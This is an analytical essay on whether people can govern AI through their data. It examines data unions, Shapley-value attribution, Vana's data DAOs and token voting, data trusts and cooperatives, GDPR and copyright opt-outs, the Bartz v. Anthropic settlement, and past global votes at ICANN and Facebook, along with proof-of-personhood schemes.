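All these proposals start from a person and "her" data. But any number of people can use the same data at once, which isn't true of timber or labour. In *Data for Inclusion*, a study of credit records in Uruguay, Vallarino (2025) explains that lenders can reuse a repayment record at almost no cost and without reducing its value to others. Exclusive ownership can therefore be wasteful. Henderson and Prewitt give the example of mammograms, which miss about one breast cancer in five. Hospitals hold billions of images that might train a much better detector, but the largest available datasets have only 3 to 5 million, partly because hospitals haven't found a way to pool the images without endangering patients' privacy. Ownership is also hard to enforce, because anyone who sends data over the internet sends a copy and has little control over what the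 recipient does with it.

A second difficulty is that data about one person usually reveal something about others. RadicalxChange's *The Data Freedom Act* (2019) points out that a list of what Jane buys also reveals something about what her friends and family buy. Henderson and Prewitt trace the effects of a single genetic test. The customer gets an interesting report about her ancestry, but her relatives, who may have wanted to keep theirs private, lose out. Patients gain if researchers use the data to understand a disease, and people at risk of it lose if insurers use the same data to deny them coverage. The overall effect can switch between benefit and harm at each step, but only the customer and the company agreed to the sale.

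In *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021), the legal scholar Salomé Viljoen distinguishes the vertical relation between a person and the company that collects her data from the horizontal relations between that person and everyone who resembles her. Most data law deals with the vertical relation, such as whether the company got consent or paid enough. But companies collect data mainly for what it reveals about groups of people, so the horizontal relations produce most of the value and much of the harm. For example, if people in one district of Lima share their payment records with a lender, and many of them have defaulted, the lender may charge more to a neighbour who shared nothing. Better consent forms would not help her, because she was never a party to the deal. Viljoen concludes that democratic institutions, rather than individual bargains, should determine which uses of data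 are legitimate.

Her argument bases a claim on being affected by data rather than on supplying them. If what matters is how data affect everyone they describe, the neighbour has as good a case as the people who supplied the records.

One person's data can reveal information about another, which also distorts prices. *Too Much Data* (2022), by Daron Acemoglu and three colleagues, proves this in a model of data markets. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose Rosa and Inés are sisters who live, shop and travel together, so either sister's data reveal 90 per cent of what a buyer wants to know about the other. Each values her privacy from the buyer at $50. If Rosa sells her data for $50, Inés loses $45 worth of privacy and receives nothing. Inés then has only $5 worth left to protect, so she will sell her own data for little more than $5.

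The same reasoning applies to Rosa if she expects Inés to sell. Each sister then accepts about $5, and the buyer pays $10 for data whose disclosure costs the sisters $100. The price is low because each expects the other to sell, not because they care little about privacy. If the data are worth $60 to the buyer, the sale goes ahead and leaves the sisters and the buyer $40 worse off in total.

An agreement to sell jointly or not at all would protect the sisters. They could ask for $100, and a buyer who stood to gain only $60 would walk away. This is a better argument for data unions than the analogy with work, because it doesn't depend on anyone's effort. It also explains why Henderson and Prewitt expect individual ownership to produce a race to the bottom, with people rushing to sell before someone else gives the information away. But a union can do to outsiders what Rosa did to Inés. A coalition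 of Lima's bank customers could sell data that expose people who never joined. Henderson and Prewitt want a legal framework to settle disputes between coalitions, and they concede that without one, coalitions have struggled to gain momentum.

### Measuring a contribution

A union that won a payment would have to divide it. Economists have a standard tool for such problems, the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. Imagine that the contributors join a project one at a time in a random order, and that each receives the increase in value at the moment of joining. A person's Shapley value is the average of that increase over all possible orders. For *n* contributors, let *v*(*S*) be the value of a model trained on the data of group *S*. The share of person *i* is

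φ(*i*) = (1/*n*!) × Σ [*v*(*P* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*P*)],

where the sum runs over all *n*! orders and *P* is the group that joined before *i* in each one.

Suppose that A and B both know which bacterium causes a disease, and C knows which drug kills that bacterium. A model that learns both facts can recommend a treatment worth 1. Either fact alone is worth nothing. Three people can join in six orders:

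| Order of joining | Who completes the pair of facts |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | C |
| A, C, B | C |
| B, A, C | C |
| B, C, A | C |
| C, A, B | A |
| C, B, A | B |

C completes the pair in four of the six orders, and A and B in one each, so C's share is 4/6 and A and B get 1/6 each, although C may have worked no harder. A and B receive little because either could replace the other. If a thousand people held their fact instead of two, each would receive about one millionth. Much of what ordinary people have written online is replaceable in this way, since many others have written something similar.

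An open market would treat A and B even worse, because they would undercut each other until the price of their fact fell to zero. If they sold it together as a single partner, the project would have two indispensable members, and A and B would share 1/2 rather than 1/3. So the "fair" share depends on how people organise before anyone calculates it. It also depends on whose idea of value defines *v*. Wührl and colleagues note that code may be worth more than fiction to a programming assistant, and that a second collection of novels may add less once the model has learned from the first.

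Doing the calculation exactly for a large model would also take far too much computation. Three contributors can form eight possible groups, including the empty one, but thirty can form more than a billion, and each group would need its own trained model. Researchers therefore have to approximate, often with influence functions, which estimate how a model's predictions would change if developers had left out a given training example, without retraining the model. *Under the Influence* (2026) systematically tested such methods on the initial training of language models. The examples the methods identified were relevant on average, but did not always have the property under investigation. For example, a search for the source of a model's rhymes might return prose on the same topic.

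*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that starts with a text the model has produced. The method adjusts the model slightly towards that text and slightly away from it, then looks for the training examples on which the model's predictions change most. It beat earlier methods on measures of influence, in models whose training data were public. Even so, the paper calls finding the most influential data "a fundamental open problem". *dattri-LLM* (2026), a software library for attribution in large language models, makes existing methods easier to run but doesn't settle whether their answers are right.

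Wührl and colleagues warn that "attribution" can mean three things. A developer could credit people whose work resembles an output, people whose work caused it, or everyone whose work went into the model. Resemblance is the easiest for a reader to check, but it doesn't show that the model used the work. A Shapley payment requires evidence of causation, which is the hardest to establish. Crediting everyone would be easy if developers published their training data, but commercial services don't. It is therefore practical today to pay a flat licence fee for a known collection, but not to work out a precise payment to the woman in Lima for her restaurant review.

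### How much money is at stake

Dividing the money equally avoids the problem of measuring how much each person's data contributed. If a developer had revenue of $17 billion in one quarter, an equal split among the roughly 8.3 billion people on Earth would give each person about $2 before costs. A developer that spent more than it took in would have no profits to share.

AI developers' combined revenue may grow enormously. If AI profits reached 1 per cent of world output, the threshold in one version of the Windfall Clause, dividing them equally would give each person in the world roughly $150 a year. That would matter a great deal to the poorest people, but it would not give them a say in how AI is overseen.

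Dividing the money by contribution would miss many of the people who need it most. Vallarino simulated what happened in Uruguay when a credit score began to count evidence of good behaviour, such as regular repayments, as well as defaults. Households between the third and sixth tenths of the income distribution gained most. The poorest two tenths gained little, probably because many of them had no formal credit or left too few records for the score to use. Payment for training data would probably have the same bias, favouring people who write a lot in widely used languages over people like the farmer who has never put anything online.

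### Withdrawing data and withholding it

Some contributors want their work out of the model more than they want money. This is difficult because a trained model has no separate file for each contributor that could be deleted. Every training example slightly changes many of the model's internal numbers, and later examples change them again. The surest remedy is to retrain the model from scratch without the disputed data, which is extremely expensive for the largest models. Developers can instead train a finished model to stop producing certain material, but it is hard to prove that none of it remains. *From property to power* (Kamp), an article on data governance by two company lawyers, adds that a model's "memory" is hard to erase and that the model can also infer things well beyond what people originally supplied. If Inés had her data removed, a model that still had Rosa's could infer most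 of the same things about Inés.

Developers could design models so that people can later withdraw their data. Wührl and colleagues describe a proposal to train separate parts of a model on datasets from different, known owners. The developer could then see how much each dataset contributed and, in principle, switch off the part trained on a dataset when its owner withdrew it. This might suit a newspaper archive, but it would hardly suit millions of individuals who each supplied a few hundred sentences.

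Contributors can also threaten to withhold new data. *Data Leverage* (2020) describes research on how people might force a company to change its practices by withholding their data or giving it to another company. These tactics put pressure on a developer only to the extent that the developer needs new human data, and they do not affect copies the developer already has.

Two training methods reduce that need. Developers can train a model on synthetic data, which another model has generated. They can also use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and the training strengthens whatever earned a high score. If a computer can check the answer, as it can for a formal proof or many programming exercises, nobody has to write a solution for the model to copy. People may still design the tasks, but a few hundred paid specialists can do that, so developers could continue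 even if everyone else went on strike.

Wührl and colleagues concede that synthetic data might defeat the effort to sustain creators, but think it unlikely. Facts and language keep changing, they argue, so somebody has to report them. Readers also care who wrote a book; otherwise new novelists could never compete with the free classics. They add that synthetic data come from a model that itself learned from people, so ignoring those people's claim would let any developer evade it by passing their work through a second model. This last reply supports the moral claim of past contributors but not their bargaining power, since a developer may owe them a great deal and yet no longer need them.

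Most creators were already in a weak position. Wührl and colleagues count at least 26 deals in which publishers and platforms licensed material to AI companies without the creators' consent. Even publishers have little leverage if a developer can use their work without a licence. Better attribution would make contributions easier to see but would not give contributors the power to demand anything. Wührl and colleagues expect that contributors will need competition law, regulation and collective action to gain that power, as workers did in the industrial age.

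### Collective authority over data

Most data unions would have to organise strangers, whereas Indigenous peoples often already have their own institutions and long experience of outsiders who collected knowledge from them and gave little back. The movement for Indigenous data sovereignty holds that these peoples have a right to govern data about their members, lands and cultures. In 2019 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance, a network of researchers and advocates, summarised its demands as the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics). Under these principles, Indigenous peoples should benefit from data about them and have the authority to decide how others use it. Those who work with the data have a responsibility to show how they support Indigenous self-determination, and should put Indigenous peoples' rights and wellbeing first at every stage.

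These principles suit relational data much better than individual ownership does. If a recording of a ceremony reveals something about a whole community, one singer's consent is not enough, and the community can refuse a use that the singer would have accepted. Communities can use labels from the organisation Local Contexts to attach their permissions to the data, so that every copy includes them.

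Collective authority has its own drawbacks. Somebody must decide who speaks for the community, and elders may forbid a member to share her own story. Collective authority is also hard to extend to most training data. People who have written restaurant reviews in Spanish, for example, have no council, no shared history of dispossession and no procedure for agreeing on a position. Authority over a community's data lets the community keep those data out of a model, or set conditions on their use, but doesn't by itself let it stop a dangerous model trained on other people's data.

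### From consent to control of the model

*Govern the Model, Not Only the Data* (Perry, Boudiaf and colleagues, 2026) found a similar limit in trusts and cooperatives run by artists. The paper distinguishes three layers at which a group can control its work. Storage concerns where the files are and who can open them. Circulation covers licences, payment and the right to withdraw. Learning includes both training a model and controlling the model that results. Artists had established real control over storage and circulation. In learning, some had won the right to consent to training, but almost none had a say over the finished model.

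The Choral Data Trust, a project of the Serpentine gallery in London, shows that even careful consent to training may not give people control over the resulting model. Fifteen British choirs recorded a dataset for training AI. The project appointed a steward for the data and worked out rules with legal advisers, and the choirs agreed to the training. But they don't decide who may adapt the model, on what terms it circulates, or what happens to it after the exhibition for which it was made. Other tools have similar gaps. Fairly Trained certifies that a developer had licences for its training data, but the certification does not cover what the developer does next. Creative Commons has proposed signals by which authors can ask for any model trained on their work to be open to all, but developers can choose not to honour them.

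Keeping people's data private doesn't give them a say over the model trained on it either. Google's phone keyboard, Gboard, learns from what people type without collecting their text. Each phone calculates an adjustment to the model and sends only that to a central server. The server combines the adjustments from many phones to update the model, which Google keeps.

Contributors could try to write control of the model into their licences. A choir might agree to training only if it could veto any later commercial use. Perry and colleagues want contributors to be able to state such terms for a trained model, but say that artists lack the legal instruments and even the vocabulary to do so. The idea seems workable for fifteen choirs that a developer knows by name. With millions of contributors, individual vetoes would let any one of them block the model. The contributors would therefore need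 a common procedure for deciding, and would face the boundary problem again.

If contributors to the stronger model had been asked for consent, it would have been before training began, when nobody knew that the model would be able to break into banks. Agreeing to let a model learn from a restaurant review is very different from agreeing to its release. A second vote, after the developer had tested the model, would let contributors decide knowing the risks. But it would still exclude a farmer who never wrote anything online, even if his savings were in one of those banks.

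## What happens when people try to govern AI through their data?

Contributors who want a continuing say in a model, rather than one chance to refuse its training, need a body in which they can vote. Vana, a network that began as an MIT class project, set out to create such bodies. Its founders wanted users to share in deals like Reddit's February 2024 agreement to let Google train AI models on Reddit posts for $60 million. Winn notes in *Vana is letting users own a piece of the AI models*, a 2025 MIT News profile, that the people who wrote the posts took no part in the talks.

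### From a Reddit file to a vote

Many large platforms must give users a copy of their data on request. A Reddit user can download her posts, comments and messages, encrypt the file and upload it to a pool on Vana. Vana called these pools data DAOs. A DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, is a group whose rules run as programs on a blockchain, which is a shared record that many computers store and keep identical.

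The pool then has to check that she isn't uploading somebody else's file, or the same file twice, and Vana's *Proof of contribution* describes how. She pays a small fee, and the network assigns her file to a computer with special hardware that hides the data even from the computer's owner. That computer decrypts the file and runs the pool's test, which can check whether the data are genuine, hers, useful and new to the pool. The test produces a score from 0 to 1, which goes on the blockchain and helps determine how many tokens she receives. Each pool writes its own test, so whoever writes it decides what a contribution is worth.

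The tokens serve as both money and votes. An AI developer that wants the data has to buy tokens and destroy them, and *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of projects that combine AI with blockchains, puts the contributors' share of these fees at 80 per cent. Token holders also vote on how to check data, what economic terms to set and who gets access, according to Vana's *What are DataDAOs?*. But outside money also influenced which pools were rewarded. For a time, Vana paid additional rewards to only 16 pools in each 21-day cycle, and it ranked pools entirely by how much of the network's own currency people had staked on them (locked up in their support), according to its *FAQ*.

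Winn reported over a million users and more than 20 active pools, but most of those users had probably never put data into a pool. Winn also wrote that more than 140,000 people had contributed their Reddit data, but the Reddit pool's own account, rDataDAO's *Tokenomics*, lists 141,000 people as having "expressed interest". Only 21,000 had uploaded anything. A later pool for Instagram data, VDataDAO, called itself the largest and most active community on Vana and claimed just over 50,000 members, so it would take about 20 pools of that size to reach a million users.

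### What the Reddit pool decided

The Reddit pool, rDataDAO, fixed its supply at 30 million tokens and gave 20 million of them to Reddit users according to their karma, Reddit's score for how well other users have received someone's posts. Popular posters therefore started with more votes. Three of the pool's decisions show how the voting worked:

| Proposal | Tokens in favour | Other tokens cast | Share of all tokens that voted |
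|---|---|---|---|
| Move the pool to Vana's own blockchain | 1.33 million | 45,000 | 4.6% |
| License data for the Collective-1 model | 4.51 million | 29,000 | 15% |
| Adopt a new voting system | 4.72 million | 53,000 | 16% |

Even counting only the 20 million tokens given to Reddit users, fewer than a quarter were cast in any of these votes. The totals don't show how many people voted, since one person can hold a million tokens.

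The second vote, in April 2025, came closest to giving holders the kind of power that contributors to a model might want. rDataDAO's *Approve Data License Sale to Flower AI (VRC-15 Compliant)* asked holders to let a company use part of the Reddit data to train an AI model. They had two days to vote and could veto this use of the pool's data. The proposal named no price. It assigned the proceeds to running costs, marketing and finding more data, and left any payment to contributors for a separate vote.

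AlphaGrowth's *r/DataDAO (rdat) Token Crypto Analytics & User Data* has listed the pool's tokens at about one US cent each. If the pool had divided its 20 million tokens equally among the 21,000 people who uploaded data, each would have had about 950 tokens, worth roughly $9. At the same price, anyone with $45,000 could have bought enough tokens to outvote everyone who took part in the licensing decision, though buying that many would have raised the price. A developer could, in principle, buy control of a pool and approve its own licence to the data.

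### Collective-1 and the 2026 upgrade

The licensed data were for Collective-1, which Vana and the software company Flower Labs announced as the first foundation model that its users would own. (A foundation model is a general-purpose model that others can adapt.) Flower (2025) wrote that people shared their data expecting payment and part-ownership of the models trained on it. Raymond, in *Vana announces first Collective Owned AI model*, reports that Vana's co-founder Anna Kazlauskas specified 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and private data from over a million users. She hoped to reach 100 million users and build better AI than any centralised laboratory. For comparison, BLOOM, the model that volunteers had built three years earlier, had 176 billion parameters.

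Vana planned to increase participation tenfold by the end of 2025. In autumn 2026 it counted 1.5 million users, about 50% more than in Winn's profile. In describing its network, Vana lists transactions, apps and pools, but mentions Collective-1 only through an old announcement. A contest for new apps in summer 2026 drew 18,000 people who brought their own data, and that number may better indicate how many users are active.

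On September 21, 2026, Vana completed an upgrade that changed its main service. A person now connects her accounts and gives an app permission to read particular data for a stated purpose and period. She can withdraw the permission later, and the network records every use. An app can also receive an answer computed from her data, such as how well she slept last week, without seeing the nightly records. There is a fee each time an app reads data, and part of it goes to people who stake money on the computers that carry the data.

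Pools still exist, but Vana now wants people to call them "Data Collectives" rather than data DAOs, and to describe the network in terms of "data portability" rather than "user-owned" data. Portability may be the more useful product because it gives people control over which apps see their data, which many of them want. But it moves away from the original promise that they would jointly own and govern models.

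Winn reports one case in which contributors had a real say over a finished model. Members of the Reddit pool set the terms of use for a model that generated Reddit posts, and they kept ownership of the model. However, it posed little danger to anyone outside the pool.

### One token, one vote

Most DAOs use token-weighted voting, in which a person's votes are proportional to her tokens. The usual defence is that people with more at stake should have more influence, which resembles Brighouse and Fleurbaey's case for proportionality. But tokens measure only a financial stake. A hospital patient whom a model might harm has no votes unless she buys tokens, and a trader with no interest in hospitals can outvote her by buying thousands.

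In practice, a few large holders usually dominate. The analytics company Chainalysis found that 1 per cent of holders had 90 per cent of the voting power across ten major DAOs, according to BlockEden.xyz (2026), a blockchain company's blog. DL News' *New Cambridge research finds ‘shocking’ concentration of power in DAO governance* reports that a Cambridge research centre compared the concentration of power in financial DAOs to that of the world's most unequal countries. Small holders can lend their votes to a delegate, which raises participation but creates new concentrations of power. The Defiant's *ECB Study Concludes DeFi DAOs Aren't as Decentralized as They Claim* reports that a European Central Bank study found the venture capital firm a16z was the top voter at Uniswap, a large currency exchange.

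Concentrated token ownership matters because a large holder may vote for something that harms everyone else. *Decentralized Autonomous Organization Governance* models this choice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a proposal would pay one large holder $3 million privately and destroy $5 million of the organisation's value. A holder with 80 per cent of the tokens would lose $4 million on them, so she votes against it. A holder with 40 per cent can buy another 10 per cent or so to get a majority. He then loses about $2.5 million on his tokens, so he still profits if fees and higher prices cost him less than about $500,000. A holder with 2 per cent would have to buy nearly half of all tokens, which would probably drive the price too high for him to profit. The danger is greatest when somebody holds a large minority of the tokens.

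The same study examined 570 DAOs between 2020 and 2024. When voting power became one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation) more concentrated, growth in deposits was 3.9 percentage points lower the following week. This is a correlation, and it could arise because small holders stop voting in organisations that are already in trouble. DAOs that gave more votes to people who locked up their tokens for longer grew faster, as the model predicts, because a holder who can't sell quickly has more to lose from a bad decision.

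rDataDAO's *Activate vRDAT Voting System on Vana Chain Post RDAT Migration* proposed another remedy for the Reddit pool: quadratic voting, in which *n* votes cost *n*² tokens. Someone with 10,000 tokens gets 100 votes, only ten times as many as someone with 100 tokens. But if the richer holder splits her tokens evenly among 100 accounts, each account gets 10 votes and she has 1,000. The proposal made the voting tokens non-transferable, but that doesn't stop anyone from dividing ordinary tokens among several accounts first. Preventing that requires proof of personhood, a way to show that each account belongs to a different human being. Members approved the system almost unanimously, to begin only after half the circulating tokens had moved to Vana's blockchain.

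A DAO for advanced AI would also have trouble enforcing its decisions. A blockchain can automatically carry out a vote to spend the group's money, but it can't change a model on a developer's own computers. Allen and colleagues suggest that developers could put down a deposit and lose it if they failed to prove they had trained a model as the members decided. The methods for proving this are far from ready for the largest models. Existing DAOs for AI networks mostly decide technical settings and rewards.

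### Trusts and cooperatives

*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) compares data trusts and data cooperatives, two older ideas that don't need tokens. In a data trust, people transfer control over their data to a trustee, who has a legal duty to use it in their interest. Some advocates want many trusts with different terms, so that a dissatisfied member can move to another. Each trust's rules determine whether members can instruct the trustee or can only leave.

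A data cooperative belongs to its members, much as a credit union does. They elect its managers, share any surplus and can change its rules. This gives them more power than most trusts would, but they have to do more of the work. Garrido-Merchán adds that large cooperatives struggle to check whether members follow the rules, and that few have the computing power to do much with their data. He expects cooperatives to last only if they can combine data with computing power.

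The TRANSFER Data Trust, a cooperative despite its name, has survived on a small scale. Artists formed it after their gallery dissolved in 2023 and returned its assets to them. Perry and colleagues report that each studio keeps its own archive, with copies at other studios in case one is lost. Members vote every quarter on who should run the trust and share a commission on sales every year. Members can withdraw their work from the archive, but not from a model that has already learned from it. Perry and colleagues also warn that maintaining such bodies is often unpaid work, so it falls to whoever can afford to do it.

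Cooperatives for health data have lasted longer. Members of MIDATA, a cooperative founded in Switzerland in 2015, store copies of their medical records and decide whether to share them with particular research projects. Researchers often need a particular group's records and cannot get them elsewhere, which gives patients some bargaining power. Developers of general-purpose models depend less on any one group's data. No data trust or cooperative is known to have changed what a leading developer trained or released.

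The fifteen choirs that recorded a dataset with the Serpentine gallery had more influence than most contributors, because the dataset did not exist until they agreed to sing. People whose posts are already in a training set don't have that bargaining position. *My Voice, Your Voice, Our Voice* (Ding et al., 2024) describes how the project surveyed the singers' attitudes to AI and tested an intermediary that would govern the recordings on their behalf.

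### Rights that courts and regulators enforce

Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can see the data a company holds about them, object to some uses and ask for deletion, all without joining anything. But in December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, accepted that a developer may rely on its own "legitimate interests" instead of people's consent if it needs the data and their rights don't outweigh those interests.

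Meta relied on the legitimate-interests ground in 2025 to train AI on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts. A consumer group asked a court in Cologne to stop it, and the court refused. Users could object by filling in a form, but Meta could still learn about them from what their friends posted. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing this ground for AI into the law, together with an unconditional right to object. That right lets people block the use of their own data but doesn't affect the rest of the model. The woman in Lima would usually have to rely on Peruvian law instead.

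Copyright law offers a different opt-out. Since 2019, EU law has let developers copy works for data mining, which regulators take to include AI training, if they can lawfully access the works and the owner has not reserved the rights. For online works, the owner must reserve them in a form that software can read. Websites often do this with a small file that lists the pages automated visitors should avoid. The operator controls that file, so a person who writes a restaurant review on somebody else's site depends on the operator to opt out for her, and the operator may prefer to sell access, as Reddit did.

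Licensing can also let authors decide whether their books are used. In 2024 the publisher HarperCollins offered some of its authors a three-year licence that let a technology company train a model on their books. The deal paid $5,000 per title, split equally between author and publisher. Authors were free to decline, but accepting gave them no influence over the model.

The largest payment so far came from *Bartz v. Anthropic*, in which three authors sued Anthropic for copying their books without permission. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training a model on books was fair use, which US copyright law allows without the owner's consent. He also ruled that fair use did not cover Anthropic's library of pirated books, of which it had downloaded more than seven million copies. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 works, before legal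 fees.

To qualify for payment, a book needed a standard identification number and had to appear in one of two pirate libraries from which Anthropic had downloaded files. Its owner also had to have registered the copyright in the United States within three months of publication, or within five years if Anthropic had not yet downloaded the book. These rules excluded many foreign and self-published authors, and everyone whose writing was not a book. Authors often had to share the payment with their publishers.

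Alsup gave the settlement preliminary approval in September 2025. Anthropic agreed to pay the fund in four instalments, the last due two years later, and rights holders could not be paid until the court gave final approval. The company also agreed to destroy the pirated files. It did not have to withdraw or retrain any model, and authors got no say over future models. The settlement covered only past conduct, so authors can still sue over later copying or what the models produce. But because the ruling allowed the training itself, another developer could avoid a similar bill by buying one copy of each book.

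Regulators can go further and order a company to delete a model. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, delete face recognition models that it had trained on users' photographs without properly asking them. The European Data Protection Board has said that regulators may order a company to erase a model built on unlawfully processed data. People's data claims can therefore end a model, but only if the developer broke data law and the regulator chooses to act. These powers would not stop a developer that obtained all its data lawfully from releasing a model that can hack into banks.

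### Would time and legal backing help?

Defenders can fairly reply that most of these schemes are only a few years old, and that trade unions also achieved little before the law protected them. Garrido-Merchán treats legal recognition of a community's right to organise as a condition for lasting self-government. The Bartz case partly supports this view, because the authors had a statute and a court behind them and got about $3,000 a book, while members of the Reddit pool had only a contract and a token worth a cent.

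Newness explains less of the trouble with token voting. Allen and colleagues observe that DAOs have existed for about a decade and that their familiar problems include low turnout, vote buying and the concentration of power in a few hands. They also see little commercial reason for leading developers to give up control unless regulators press them to or it gives them an advantage over competitors.

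*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) proposes much stronger backing in the form of a public data trust, which would collect text and images from the internet on everyone's behalf and license them to developers for a percentage of their revenue. The trust would also need ways to get developers to use no other source. If a law made its licence compulsory, the trust could attach conditions, such as an outside safety test before any release. Contributors would then have some influence over the stronger model, at least while its developer still needed their data.

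Such a trust would get its power from the legislature that created it. If the legislature could make developers obey the trust, it could also require the safety test directly. It would then have no obvious reason to let only people who had supplied data decide what counts as passing, and could also give a vote to the farmer with savings in a vulnerable bank.

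## Could everyone vote directly?

The simplest way to include the farmer is to give every adult in the world one equal vote. Nobody has tried this for AI. Two organisations have asked internet users around the world to vote on how they should operate, but both gave up the practice.

### The ICANN election of 2000

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) is a Californian nonprofit that coordinates the internet's names and addresses. It began work in 1998, as the US government started to hand over that job. The original plan reserved nine board seats for directors representing ordinary users. The board first wanted a council to pick them, but after fierce objections at a meeting in Cairo, it agreed that users would directly elect five directors, one for each region of the world.

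Anyone with an email address and a verifiable physical address could become an ICANN member for free, according to the *Report on the Global, On-Line, Direct Elections*, by an observer from the Carter Center, a charity that monitors elections. Applicants filled in an online form, waited for a letter containing a PIN, and returned to the website to activate their membership. ICANN expected about 20,000 applicants and got about 158,000. A late rush, mostly from Asia, overwhelmed its server, and nobody knows how many people gave up. ICANN rejected calls to extend the deadline.

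More dropped out at the next stage. The NGO and Academic ICANN Study's *The Public Voice, Legitimacy, and ICANN* (2001) counted 176,837 registrations, but 9 per cent were duplicates and many others were invalid. The post office returned the letters for another 6 per cent. Many more letters probably got lost, especially in countries that use other scripts, because ICANN had written all the addresses in the Latin alphabet. By the deadline, 76,183 people had activated their membership, according to ICANN's *Final Total of Activated At Large Members* (2000). Of these, 34,035 voted.

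| Region | Activated members | Votes | Turnout | Winner's share of first choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia-Pacific | 38,246 | 17,745 | 46% | 79% |
| Europe | 23,442 | 11,309 | 48% | 52% |
| North America | 10,632 | 3,449 | 32% | 31% |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 3,548 | 1,402 | 40% | 67% |
| Africa | 315 | 130 | 41% | 52% |

These turnouts look respectable only because the members had already made the effort to join. The voters made up less than 0.02 per cent of internet users at the time.

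Because the seats were regional, no single country could win all five, but a vote in Africa counted for more than 130 times as much as one in Asia-Pacific. The African winner, Nii Quaynor, needed only about 68 votes, and the runner-up would have had a majority with another 70.

It would not have been hard to find 70. The Carter Center's observer thought that a person could easily register several times with different email addresses, and that an organised group could do so often enough to change the result. Somebody in Asia apparently registered people in batches, and a Japanese company and some Japanese government agencies apparently solicited votes for a Japanese candidate. Technical faults also kept voters out for half of the first day. The Carter Center (2000) still called the election "reasonably free, open, and competitive" in a press release the day after the polls closed. Its observer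 noted that some people saw the low stakes as the real safeguard, since nobody would bother to steal such an election. A vote on releasing a model worth billions of dollars would not have that protection.

ICANN never held a second election. Its *Regular Meeting of the Board Minutes* (2002) show that directors doubted whether such elections could be fair, valid or affordable with "an easily captureable pool of self-selected and largely unverifiable voters". One director, Amadeu Abril i Abril, complained that online voting had no defined electorate, an example of the boundary problem. The board voted 14 to 1, with two abstentions, to look for other ways to involve users.

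Karl Auerbach, the North American winner, whom ClickZ's *The Election Is Over* (2000) had described as a fierce critic of ICANN, cast the vote against. He pointed out that he and the other elected directors would lose their seats. But three of the five elected directors voted for the resolution, which suggests that insiders were not simply getting rid of troublesome outsiders. One of the three, Ivan Moura Campos, warned that voting without real participation was at best a smokescreen. Users could now expect only an advisory committee with no vote. Internet News' *Directors Approve Lynn Reform* quotes one campaigner who thought this would make them "a volunteer focus group" for ICANN's staff.

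### Facebook's votes on its own rules

In 2009, after a backlash over its terms of service, Facebook began letting users vote on changes to its policies. The result was binding only if at least 30 per cent of active users took part, and was otherwise advisory.

| Vote | Active users | Voters | Turnout | Majority | What Facebook did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | About 200 million | Over 600,000 | 0.32% | About 75% for the new policies | Adopted them |
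| June 2012 | Over 900 million | 342,632 | 0.04% | 87% for the old policies | Adopted the new ones |
| December 2012 | Over 1 billion | 668,872 | 0.07% | 88% for the old policies | Adopted the new ones |

Facebook's 2009 vote fell about 59 million votes short of the threshold. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did* (2009), Facebook waived the rule and accepted the result, which favoured its own proposal. It also talked of lowering the threshold, but this was still 30 per cent in 2012, when Facebook overruled two user votes against the company. Researchers had already called the 2009 vote "democracy theatre", ITPro's *Facebook vote confirms new terms despite low turnout* reported.

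Facebook's December 2012 proposal was to end user votes. More than 20,000 comments had triggered the ballot, according to The Daily Dot, so some users clearly cared. Schrage (2012) wrote for the company in *Our Site Governance Vote* that it had publicised the vote through emails and news feeds, and that it would rely on comments from then on. Users had been given a week to compare long legal documents, in a vote that would almost certainly not count. Turnout might be higher for a vote on whether to release a dangerous model, but neither precedent gives much reason to expect a majority of the world to take part.

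Low turnout reduces the number of false votes needed to change a result. In Facebook's last vote, 589,141 people voted to keep the old policies and 79,731 voted for the new ones. Another 509,411 votes for the new policies from false accounts would have reversed the majority. That is about one false account for every 2,000 accounts on the site. Facebook had told US regulators a few months earlier that roughly 83 million of its accounts were duplicates or otherwise not genuine.

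The same calculation works for any vote. If *N* people may vote, a share *t* of them do, and the winner's lead is a share *m* of the votes, an attacker needs just over *N* × *t* × *m* false votes to overturn the result. The world has roughly 6 billion adults. At the turnout of Facebook's last vote, they would cast about 4 million votes, and if the result were 52 to 48 per cent, about 160,000 false votes could overturn it.

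A turnout threshold makes this harder, because the attacker has to reach it too. But a threshold of 30 per cent would also have cancelled every honest result from Facebook's users.

### Proving that each voter is a different person

A world vote would therefore need proof of personhood. The largest biometric project for this is World, whose co-founder Sam Altman also runs OpenAI. *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* (Torpey, 2026) describes how a device called the Orb photographs a person's face and irises. Software turns the iris pattern into a code and compares it with the codes of everyone already enrolled. If none match, the person gets a World ID on their phone.

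She could then vote with a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that shows she holds a valid ID without revealing which one. The proof would contain a number specific to her and to that vote. If she tried to vote again, her phone would produce the same number and the system would reject the second vote.

World had scanned about 17.9 million people's irises by April 2026, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026). By July it had scanned over 18 million, and The Block's *World Foundation raises $52.5 million in WLD token sale with one-year lockup* reported that about 21 million more people had joined without a scan. So about 0.3 per cent of the world's adults could use an iris scan to vote. People in more than 150 countries can now download the app, but they must still visit an Orb to prove they are human, according to EconoTimes' *World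 Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026).

Several governments have restricted the project, often because it gave people cryptocurrency for their scans. Torpey reports that Kenya's High Court ordered the project to delete the data collected there because the payment had induced people to consent. The Philippine privacy regulator ordered it to stop operating in 2025 for a similar reason, and judged iris scans excessive for proving that someone is human, according to GMA Network's *NPC orders Tools for Humanity to stop operations over data privacy concerns*.

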